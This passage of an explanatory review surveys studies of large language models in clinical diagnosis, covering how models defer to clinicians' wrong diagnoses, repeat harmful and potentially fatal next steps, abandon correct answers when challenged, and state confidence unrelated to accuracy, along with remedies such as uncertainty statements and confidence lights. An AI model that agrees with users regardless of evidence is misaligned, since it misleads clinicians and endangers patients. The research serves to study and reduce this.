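In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez and colleagues applied this method to 61 case records that the New England Journal of Medicine published between January 2024 and January 2026. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, many of which differed only in how much "reasoning", or working, the model generated before its answer.

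Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received expert reasoning, which listed possible diagnoses, including the right one, and sensible next steps. In the third, the researchers made this reasoning misleading by deleting the right diagnosis and replacing the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. They instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor.

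The models' answers moved towards the doctor's anyway, as they had with real doctors in Everett's trial. The models named at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs without any input from a doctor, and in 93.5% after they received the expert's list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Steering on next steps ranged from 7 percentage points for one version of Gemini 3 Pro to 53 for GPT-4o.

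### Sound and misleading reasoning

The table shows how often the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's list, for six of the 21 configurations. Some of the figures combine results that the study gives separately for older and newer cases.

| Model | Case alone | With expert reasoning | With misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
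| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

Expert reasoning raised the scores of all 21 configurations by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain comes from copying, because a model could improve its score by repeating a list that contained the answer. All 21 also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, which copying would not explain unless they copied the order too. But a doctor whose list already includes the right diagnosis gains little from seeing it again in the model's list.

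Misleading reasoning lowered the score by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, more than half its score. Penda's AI Consult, which reads and comments on the clinician's own diagnosis, uses GPT-4o.

More reasoning seemed to reduce the loss for some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at the higher settings. The reasoning version of Qwen3 lost 3.9 points, while the non-reasoning version lost 11.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such pattern.

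The misleading list left out the right diagnosis without arguing against it, and some models then left it out too. A doctor who reads such a reply as a full review of the case could make an omission error because their own list had left out the diagnosis.

The averages may understate the danger, because some of the published cases may have been in the models' training data. Lopez and colleagues compared cases from before and after each model's training data ended and reported no consistent difference in accuracy. In their detailed results, however, misleading reasoning did more damage on the newer cases. Across the 17 configurations with cases in both groups, it reduced how often the models included the right diagnosis by less than 1 point on the older cases and by nearly 6 on the newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1 point on the older cases and lost 7.5 on the newer ones.

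Each group had only about 20 to 40 cases, and the newer cases may have differed in other ways. Still, a model is presumably harder to mislead about a case in its training data. A doctor's next patient will not be in that data, so the larger figure is probably the better guide.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o 25 answers by doctors in Everett's trial, none of which included the right diagnosis. GPT-4o named the right diagnosis in 96% of runs without the doctor's answer and 61% with it. Most of the drop came from one of the five patients, for whom the figure fell from 90% to 2%. For three of the others, it stayed at 100%. A model's average resistance to doctors' wrong answers may therefore be a poor guide to its resistance for a particular patient.

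### Harmful suggestions that the models repeated

Some of the misleading next steps could hurt the patient, for example by delaying a necessary treatment or adding an invasive procedure. Doctors rated the potential harm of each one on a World Health Organization scale. Of the 246 suggestions they judged harmful, 27 could have led to death. The table shows the share that each model repeated in at least one of its 20 runs.

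| Potential harm | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | Average of all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 91.5% | 59.3% | 39.0% | 58.4% |
| Moderate | 87.9% | 90.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% | 54.6% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 82.0% | 37.7% | 31.1% | 41.0% |
| Death | 77.8% | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 32.1% |

Fourteen of the configurations repeated fewer suggestions at each step up in severity, so they seem to have applied some judgment. GPT-4o applied very little, repeating 21 of the 27 potentially fatal suggestions.

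These percentages exaggerate what a doctor would see, since a doctor normally reads one reply, not 20. They also include suggestions that the model would have made without the doctor. When Lopez and colleagues subtracted those, overlap with the harmful suggestions rose by 34 percentage points for GPT-4o but by at most about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini would therefore have made most of its bad suggestions anyway, so they reflect poor accuracy rather than steering by the doctor.

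Harmful suggestions often appeared in only a few runs, so the researchers propose asking the same question many times and keeping only the steps that appear in more than half of the replies. On average, this reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73% of the helpful ones. The comparison overstates the benefit, because the first figure counts suggestions that appeared even once in 20 replies. GPT-4o also repeated eight of the 27 potentially fatal suggestions in most of its replies, so the filter would have kept them.

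### Models that give way and models that do not

A doctor may also argue with a reply. To simulate this, Lopez and colleagues took runs in which the right diagnosis was on the model's list and asked the model to choose one diagnosis. The simulated doctor then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
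|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The ideal model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. GPT-4o and Llama accepted the doctor's suggestion almost every time, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o accepted 78.5% of the time even when only an inexperienced doctor would have suggested the diagnosis. With reasoning, GPT-5 and Qwen3 rarely gave up a right answer, but they also rarely accepted a correction from a doctor who had spotted their mistake.

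Citing evidence for a wrong diagnosis had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a right diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the doctor cited evidence from the case for the wrong one, but in only 16.5% when the doctor simply stated it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% with evidence and 73.9% without. The researchers suggest that Claude may treat a bare statement as an authoritative judgment, though they did not test this. Doctors therefore can't rely on the same way of wording a disagreement for every model.

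A model that copes with a doctor's misleading list may still change its answer when challenged. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to diagnose 897 cases and then challenged each answer four times, from mild confusion to open scepticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had coped fairly well with misleading lists, but here it changed 56% of its diagnoses after the first challenge and 84% by the end. GPT-4o changed 61%, Gemini 3 Pro 19% and GPT-5 17%.

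The user in that study was not identified as a doctor, and the researchers counted every change, including any from a wrong diagnosis to a right one. Diagnostic skill also seems to be a poor predictor of whether a model will keep its answer. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that some of the nine models they tested diagnosed well at first but gave up right answers under pressure.

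### How much an endorsement should raise a doctor's confidence

Bayes' rule gives the confidence a person should have after receiving new evidence. Suppose a doctor's tentative diagnosis is right 75% of the time. The model endorses a right diagnosis with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability *f*. The chance that an endorsed diagnosis is right is then:

P(right, given endorsement) = 0.75*s* ÷ (0.75*s* + 0.25*f*)

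The table applies this to 400 patients. The tentative diagnosis is right for 300 of them and wrong for 100. The figures are illustrative and were not measured on any real product.

| | Discerning model (*s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1) | Compliant model (*s* = 1, *f* = 0.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses endorsed | 270 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Wrong diagnoses endorsed | 10 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Chance that an endorsed diagnosis is right | 270 ÷ 280 = 96% | 300 ÷ 397 = 76% |
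| Chance that a rejected diagnosis is right | 30 ÷ 120 = 25% | 0 ÷ 3 = 0% |

If the discerning model agrees with the doctor, the doctor's confidence should rise from 75% to about 96%, but if the compliant model agrees, it should stay almost unchanged. The doctor cannot tell from a single reply which model gave it, and the compliant model may seem better because it never contradicts a doctor who is right. If doctors stop investigating whenever the model agrees, they leave 97 wrong diagnoses unexamined with the compliant model and ten with the discerning one.

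The compliant model's rare objections, however, deserve close attention. In this example it objects in only three of 400 cases, and the doctor is wrong in all three.

The value of an endorsement depends on the ratio *s* ÷ *f*. The doctor starts with odds of 3 to 1 of being right. Agreement from the discerning model multiplies these odds by 9, to 27 to 1, while agreement from the compliant model multiplies them by only 1.03. Agreement can therefore be worth more from a model that agrees less often. In the argument experiment, GPT-5 with high reasoning was about four times as likely to accept a right diagnosis as a wrong one. Without reasoning it was about twice as likely, and GPT-4o accepted both at nearly equal rates.

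Those rates are not exactly *s* and *f*, because they come from runs in which the model had first chosen a different diagnosis. A doctor in that position should start with less than 75% confidence, since the model's first answer was already evidence against the diagnosis. The example also assumes that *f* is the same for every mistake, but a model may endorse a wrong diagnosis more often when it is plausible enough to convince a doctor.

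### Telling the model that one is unsure

Lopez and colleagues tested a simple remedy on GPT-5 (without reasoning), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They put a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the doctor's diagnoses and next steps. Misleading reasoning had lowered inclusion of the right diagnosis by 10.4, 3.2 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. Adding the statement reversed these losses in all three models, and Claude did slightly better than on the case alone (73.0% against 70.5%).

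The models still benefited from expert reasoning as much as before. This matters because doctors do not know which kind of reasoning they are offering. If doctors added the statement only when they had doubts, it would be missing from the most dangerous questions, those from doctors who are sure and wrong. Hospitals could avoid this by automatically adding the statement to every question.

A system instruction that described the user as inexperienced and prone to errors had similar effects. Averaged over the three models and the different forms of warning, the share of moderately harmful suggestions that appeared in most replies fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, and the share of severely harmful ones fell from 7.7% to 0.5%.

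The warnings worked less well on potentially fatal suggestions. GPT-5 repeated 11 of the 27 at least once without a warning, and between 10 and 14 with one. The warnings also did little to move the right diagnosis to the top of the list for GPT-5 or Gemini, although they helped Claude. A doctor who reads only the first line of the reply would often see no improvement.

It is unclear why the statement works. A model that tends to agree with its user may have less to agree with when the user expresses doubt. Whether doctors check more carefully when the model itself expresses doubt is a separate question.

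### Whether it matters that the user is a doctor

A model could reasonably give a doctor's opinion more weight than a layperson's. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, tested how far models do so. Seven models diagnosed 1,035 cases and were then told that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis was the same in both versions, and neither version added facts about the patient.

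Every model was less accurate when given the clinicians' opinion than when given the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones when given the clinicians' opinion, compared with 15 when given the neighbours'. In 88% of those 116 cases, the new diagnosis was the one the clinicians had suggested. On the largest set of cases, the four models designed for medicine were more easily swayed by the clinicians' opinion than the three general models were.

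The two versions of the opinion differed in wording as well as in source. When the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini's gap fell by about half, to 7 points. The source's status evidently mattered, but it did not account for the whole gap.

Because the clinicians in this comparison were always wrong, any deference to them counted as a failure. Zwaan and colleagues' objection to planted errors applies here too. If real clinicians are usually right, some deference may improve a model's average accuracy. However, the models already had all the findings, and the clinicians gave no argument that might have justified a different answer.

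The same study suggests that doctors may get more accurate answers if they name an alternative diagnosis. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 82.9% when the advice named both the right and the wrong diagnosis, without indicating which one clinicians favoured, and 59.4% when it named only the wrong one. A doctor could therefore ask, "Is this polymyalgia or muscle damage from her drugs?" instead of "Does this fit polymyalgia?" This helps only if the doctor has already thought of the right alternative.

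Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) also varied the user's profession in *Why LLMs Give In*. They ran five openly available models 1.2 million times on 500 health questions, each paired with a false claim. When users challenged a correct answer, the models gave in 9.0% of the time if the user was presented as a physician and 5.1% of the time if presented as a layperson. Adding the correct answer to the model's instructions lowered the overall rate only slightly, from 7.8% to 6.3%.

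The models endorsed the false claim only 2.5% of the time when it was already in the first question, a setup closer to a clinician asking for confirmation. The rate was probably low because the questions concerned established facts, such as the symptoms or causes of a disease. A model can retrieve such facts from its training or a search, but a diagnosis usually involves weighing conflicting findings. Ping and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which false claims did more harm in the first question than in a later challenge, so the effect of timing remains uncertain.

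A third test gives less support to the idea that doctors have special influence. In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed older models medical images with wrong suggestions attributed to patients, students or physicians. GPT-4.1 chose the suggested answer about 55% of the time when it came from a physician and 59% when it came from a patient, although the paper concludes that models yield more to apparent authority. These rates include wrong answers the model might have chosen without a suggestion, and the researchers kept only prompts that had misled models in early trials.

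### Newer models

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested two successors to the models in Lopez and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. A simulated patient described the symptoms and then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis that resembled the right one. Claude adopted the wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT in 15.7%, compared with an average of 32.1% for all nine models in the study. When the patient claimed to have a made-up disease, Claude never accepted the claim and GPT accepted it in 2.8% of conversations.

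GPT-5.6 Luna was less stable than one would expect from its 15.7%. It changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations, usually to something that neither it nor the patient had put first. The model therefore doesn't simply agree with the user, but its second answer has little basis, since the patient gave it no new information. The rates might be higher for doctors if these models give professional opinions the extra weight that Fang and colleagues observed.

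The choice of details can also steer a model. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar tested how a single detail influenced 22 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and 47 doctors, medical students and other clinicians. In one case, a 22-year-old man had five days of fever, cough and aching muscles. The detail was a recent trip to Nigeria, which suggests malaria, but the researchers considered an ordinary respiratory infection the most probable diagnosis.

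In the cases that both people and models answered, the people chose the diagnosis suggested by the detail 27.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 57.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 53.6%. Without the detail, neither model chose that diagnosis.

These figures probably overstate the danger. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, which had protected GPT-5 and Qwen3 from misleading lists when it was on. Some of the errors would also be harmless or even prudent. For example, a doctor should test a feverish traveller from Nigeria for malaria even if it isn't the most likely diagnosis.

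Across the full set of 100 cases, the three most advanced models chose the suggested diagnosis 50.7% of the time. An instruction to consider how common each disease is, and not to overrate vivid details, reduced that to 25.6%.

### What a simulation leaves out

These simulations measure how often a model endorses a wrong suspicion, but not how often doctors include one in a question or whether the endorsement stops them from correcting it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the models' replies affected doctors' decisions.

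A live doctor could make the outcome better or worse. Some would recognise their own list in the reply and discount it. Others would see the agreement as a second opinion, particularly if the model presented the reply as an independent analysis. GPT-4o's repetition of a dangerous next step would do little harm if the doctor was going to take it regardless of the reply, but a great deal of harm if the doctor had asked because they were having doubts.

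The simulated questions also differ from real ones. The researchers wrote short, orderly lists and arguments and used difficult cases from a leading journal. In a more typical case, the right diagnosis might be obvious enough that the model would give it regardless of what the doctor wrote, as GPT-4o did for three of the five patients from Everett's trial.

But the simulations also gave the model the whole case, including the findings that counted against the doctor's view. A real doctor may leave those findings out, as could happen in the invented polymyalgia case, and then even a model with perfect judgment and no tendency to agree with the doctor could endorse the wrong diagnosis.

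## Experiments on fluent wording, stated confidence and ways to prompt checking

A model's wrong endorsement does harm only if the doctor believes it, which may depend on the wording. Unlike a prescribing alert, a chatbot's reply can run to several paragraphs and sound confident or unsure. Many writers expect these features to make automation bias worse. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, for example, warns that a well-written answer can make a difficult case seem settled when the model had incomplete information. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it covers tested it directly.

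A direct test of fluent wording would give people the same right and wrong answers in fluent and clumsy prose. Researchers have instead varied the length, format and stated confidence of explanations, mostly with members of the public.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people in the US to estimate the probability that each of a set of answers from three language models to exam and trivia questions was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), some came with a short one (24 to 34 words), and others were a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is B." People gave higher estimates for answers with short explanations than for bare statements, and the highest for answers with long explanations.

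Long explanations raised people's confidence in the answers without helping them recognise which were right. The researchers measured recognition by calculating how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. People averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

Another 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities thus contained useful information about likely mistakes, but the explanations did not convey it.

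Most of these people knew little about the topics. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right less often than the model. A doctor reading about a familiar disease knows more to check an explanation against, so length may matter less. The short explanations were also fluent, so the experiment shows an effect of length but not of fluency.

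### Three kinds of explanation for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group of 24 worked without a model. The others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, with its mistakes left uncorrected.

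| Advice | Average length | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | Accuracy compared with no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 63 words | 15 of 20 cases | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, with reasons | 209 words | 13 of 20 | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
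| One diagnosis, explained step by step | 189 words | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

The researchers counted cases with sound explanations separately from cases with flawed ones, which is why there are ranges. Only the step-by-step explanations were clearly better than having no model (95% confidence interval for the improvement, 5.3 to 19.2 points).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot a model's mistakes, but their results support this only in comparison with a list of possible diagnoses. Radiologists who read the step-by-step explanations gave GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who read almost no explanation. They also accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the explanation was flawed (94%) as when it was sound (91%), which suggests they were not judging the diagnoses by the quality of the reasoning.

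Step-by-step explanations helped partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it worked step by step. The group that saw them still did better after a statistical adjustment for this, but the advantage disappeared in cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step explanations, 96% with lists, 90% with short answers and 78% with no model.

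The results for length are more reassuring than those of Steyvers and colleagues. The step-by-step explanations were three times as long as the short answers, but radiologists were no more likely to give GPT-4's wrong diagnosis after reading them. Perhaps length impresses specialists less, or perhaps it makes people more confident without changing many of their decisions.

The list is the more worrying format, because doctors commonly ask chatbots for lists of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. If so, a list could cause omission errors as well as commission errors. However, GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only seven cases in this format, and some radiologists would probably have made the same mistakes unaided. The paper does not report how often the control group made those mistakes,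 so we can't tell how many the list caused.

### Replies that express doubt

Wording that expresses doubt could warn readers that a model's answer may be wrong. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people thought answers that began "I am not sure" were much less likely to be correct than those that began "I am sure". The researchers then picked out the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these responses, but their own final answers were no more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A doctor could order a test or ask a colleague, so a warning might be more useful in a clinic.

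Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. The two results are compatible if doubtful wording affects people's confidence in an answer more than it affects what they do. Zhou and colleagues also found that models rarely expressed doubt unless instructed to state their confidence, and that 47% of their confident answers were wrong when they were so instructed. Training on people's ratings may partly explain this overconfidence, because raters tended to dislike text that expressed uncertainty.

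The exact phrase may matter too. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an earlier experiment on difficult medical questions, compared two ways of expressing doubt. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) report in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that replies beginning with "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but", worked less well.

Villavicencio and colleagues used similar medical questions to test numbers and colours instead of phrases. Their 192 participants were US graduates who did not have medical jobs. Each person saw eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and could open links or search the web before accepting or rejecting each one. The table shows the researchers' estimates for the four groups.

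| What the screen showed | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure of uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole reply | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading the uncertain words made people significantly more likely to agree with the model overall, although a warning should make them less likely to. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers.

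Scores for each step also discouraged checking. People who saw them opened a link for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no scores. They may have treated the scores as a check already done. Adding confidence scores to a hospital chatbot could therefore lead clinicians to make fewer independent checks, although nobody in this experiment was a clinician.

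The scores were part of the problem, because models are often confident when they are wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues kept these misleading scores to make the test realistic. Medical tests of newer models show the same weakness. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a model predicted which patients with a brain haemorrhage would later develop a shortage of blood to the brain. Its average stated confidence was about 74 out of 100 for right predictions and 73 for wrong ones.

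Stated confidence may be least useful when a clinician asks a model for confirmation. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that misleading suggestions from an apparent authority reduced models' accuracy much more than they reduced stated confidence. When questions included those suggestions, the models' confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A doctor who names the wrong diagnosis and then asks how sure the model is may get a high number that gives little indication of whether the answer is right.

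### Explanations that are easier to check

Explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for both findings in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

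In a test of whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, 731 members of the public had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because a suggested route can be easy to follow even when the right one is hard to find. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, explanations made people less likely to accept them, especially when the explanations took less effort to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for right ones.

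Many clinical explanations resemble the easy maze because checking them means repeating most of the work. To check that "the overall picture fits polymyalgia", a doctor has to go through the case again. If the reply is instead that the patient's creatine kinase is normal, the doctor only has to look for one result, and can see within seconds whether the record contains that test. Applying the maze findings to medicine is an inference, but it would help explain why opening the drug reference often did not prevent errors in the prescribing experiment.

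The argument also implies that people will check less as models improve. A simple formula shows why:

time spent per error found = time per check ÷ (chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it)

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of the model's errors. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, the doctor spends 40 minutes on checks for each error found. If it is wrong in 1%, the doctor spends 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. A busy doctor could reasonably skip most of those checks, but should still do them where an error could be fatal. A check also seems less worthwhile when the model agrees with the doctor, even if the model would have agreed with anything.

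### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make users think before accepting advice, for example by requiring an answer before the advice appears or by imposing a wait. Buçinca and colleagues tested several in an experiment with photographs of food. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, people followed wrong advice less often, but they also followed right advice less often. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

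Whether it is worth rejecting some right advice in order to reject more wrong advice depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose it is right in 90 of 100 cases, and that rejecting right advice always leads to an error while rejecting wrong advice always avoids one. If a forcing function reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points, it prevents two errors. If it also reduces acceptance of right advice by five points, it causes 4.5 errors. In an experiment with 100 cases where half of the advice was wrong, the same feature would prevent ten errors and cause 2.5. Studies with many planted errors can therefore make such features seem more useful than they would be on a ward.

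The two kinds of error are not always equally serious. A forcing function might still be justified for a decision to start chemotherapy, where wrongly following advice could do far more harm than a delay. Doctors' dislike of it would also matter less there than in a system that interrupted every question about a dose.

The forcing function closest to doctors' ordinary habits is having them answer before they see the model's answer. This adds little when a doctor asks the model for confirmation, because the doctor already has an answer and needs a reason to doubt it.

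### Arguments for both answers

One way to give people a reason to check an answer is to present the case for an alternative. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 members of the public. Each person answered four two-option questions, one on medicine and the others on law and an invented language. They then discussed each question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model's initial answer was right for three of the four. Before the discussion, half of the participants read arguments the model had written for both options.

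On average, people who had read both arguments roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's answer, while the other group raised theirs about fivefold. Those who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model's initial answer was wrong, and the researchers found no corresponding loss of accuracy when it was right.

This looks better than the trade-off with forcing functions, but the evidence is not strong. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so even the better group would have done slightly better by copying it. Recchia and colleagues did find an advantage on the questions the model got wrong, but they had not planned that analysis. If both groups were equally accurate on the other questions, the four-point gap would amount to about 16 points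 on these.

Reading both arguments also made people's final probabilities less accurate, probably because they had become more cautious about a model that was usually right. In an older fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read explanations for and against a claim were also less confident than those who read retrieved passages, both when their judgments were right and when they were wrong.

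A doctor could easily use this method by asking a model for the best case for polymyalgia and the best case for another diagnosis, which would take perhaps another minute of reading. But neither experiment involved clinicians, and the people in Recchia's study did not have to think of the alternative because it was in the question.

### Looking for evidence against the answer

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time to find mistakes. They paid 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. As before, the model was right 75% of the time.

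After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and a person who verifies one of them may take it as support for the conclusion. A doctor could make the same mistake after confirming that polymyalgia causes stiff shoulders and raised inflammation, which is true but does not rule out muscle damage from drugs.

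The list of points to investigate did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. People given the list moved less towards the model's answer than the other group when the model was right, but just as far when it was wrong. The quality of the list may explain this, since experts thought only about 40% of its points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The evidence for confirmation bias is less direct than the title suggests. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the model's answers, and they also scored 73%. Some questions may have been hard enough to mislead anyone who searched online. To measure the bias, the researchers would need to compare how often people reached the same wrong conclusion with and without seeing it first, and ten people are too few for that.

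Financial rewards did not solve the problem either. Freelancers who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer also became more confident in the model's wrong answers. In the maze experiments, by contrast, higher pay reduced over-reliance. Perhaps money makes people willing to check but does not help them interpret what they find.

Questioning the model may work better than searching for facts that support its answer. In the first study, people ended up choosing the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, combined information from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer later in the conversation. The analysis does not show how often the same questioning failed or led people away from a right answer.

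Trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* likewise described models that sounded certain and revealed their limitations only when challenged. One spoke of "a false sense of security" when the AI's idea matched their own. But challenging a model is a poor test of its diagnosis if it abandons right and wrong diagnoses equally readily, as GPT-4o did in the simulated arguments. Clinicians would learn more by asking the model which finding in the record fits the diagnosis least well, then checking that finding themselves. None of the experiments described here instructed clinicians to do this.

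### A traffic light for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the best test of a remedy with doctors. It is the second trial in which Qazi's team planted errors in a model's advice. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

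According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. Standard safety warnings stayed on screen even when the light was green.

Doctors with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The published summary does not report separate results for right and wrong advice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points in those cases. The overall gain could also combine a larger gain in those cases with a loss in the others, the pattern expected from forcing functions. The summary also does not report how much time the signals added.

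It is also unclear whether the signals made doctors check more. A red light marks the advice as doubtful as well as prompting the doctor to look again, so a doctor could score better by rejecting everything marked red without rereading the case. The researchers could separate these effects by giving some doctors a plain reminder to check and others the light. The reminder alone would probably do little, judging by the evidence from aviation, where the word "Verify" beside every directive made no difference.

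The light may work less well on mistakes that models make naturally. In this trial, people inserted errors into advice that ChatGPT would otherwise have got right, or at least had written differently, so ChatGPT and the other two models had a fair chance of detecting them. If the models share a misconception, all three may be confident in the wrong answer. The same could happen if they are given the doctor's suspected diagnosis, since each might favour it. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with cases in which the doctor is wrong first and the model agrees, and counting how often the light turns red.
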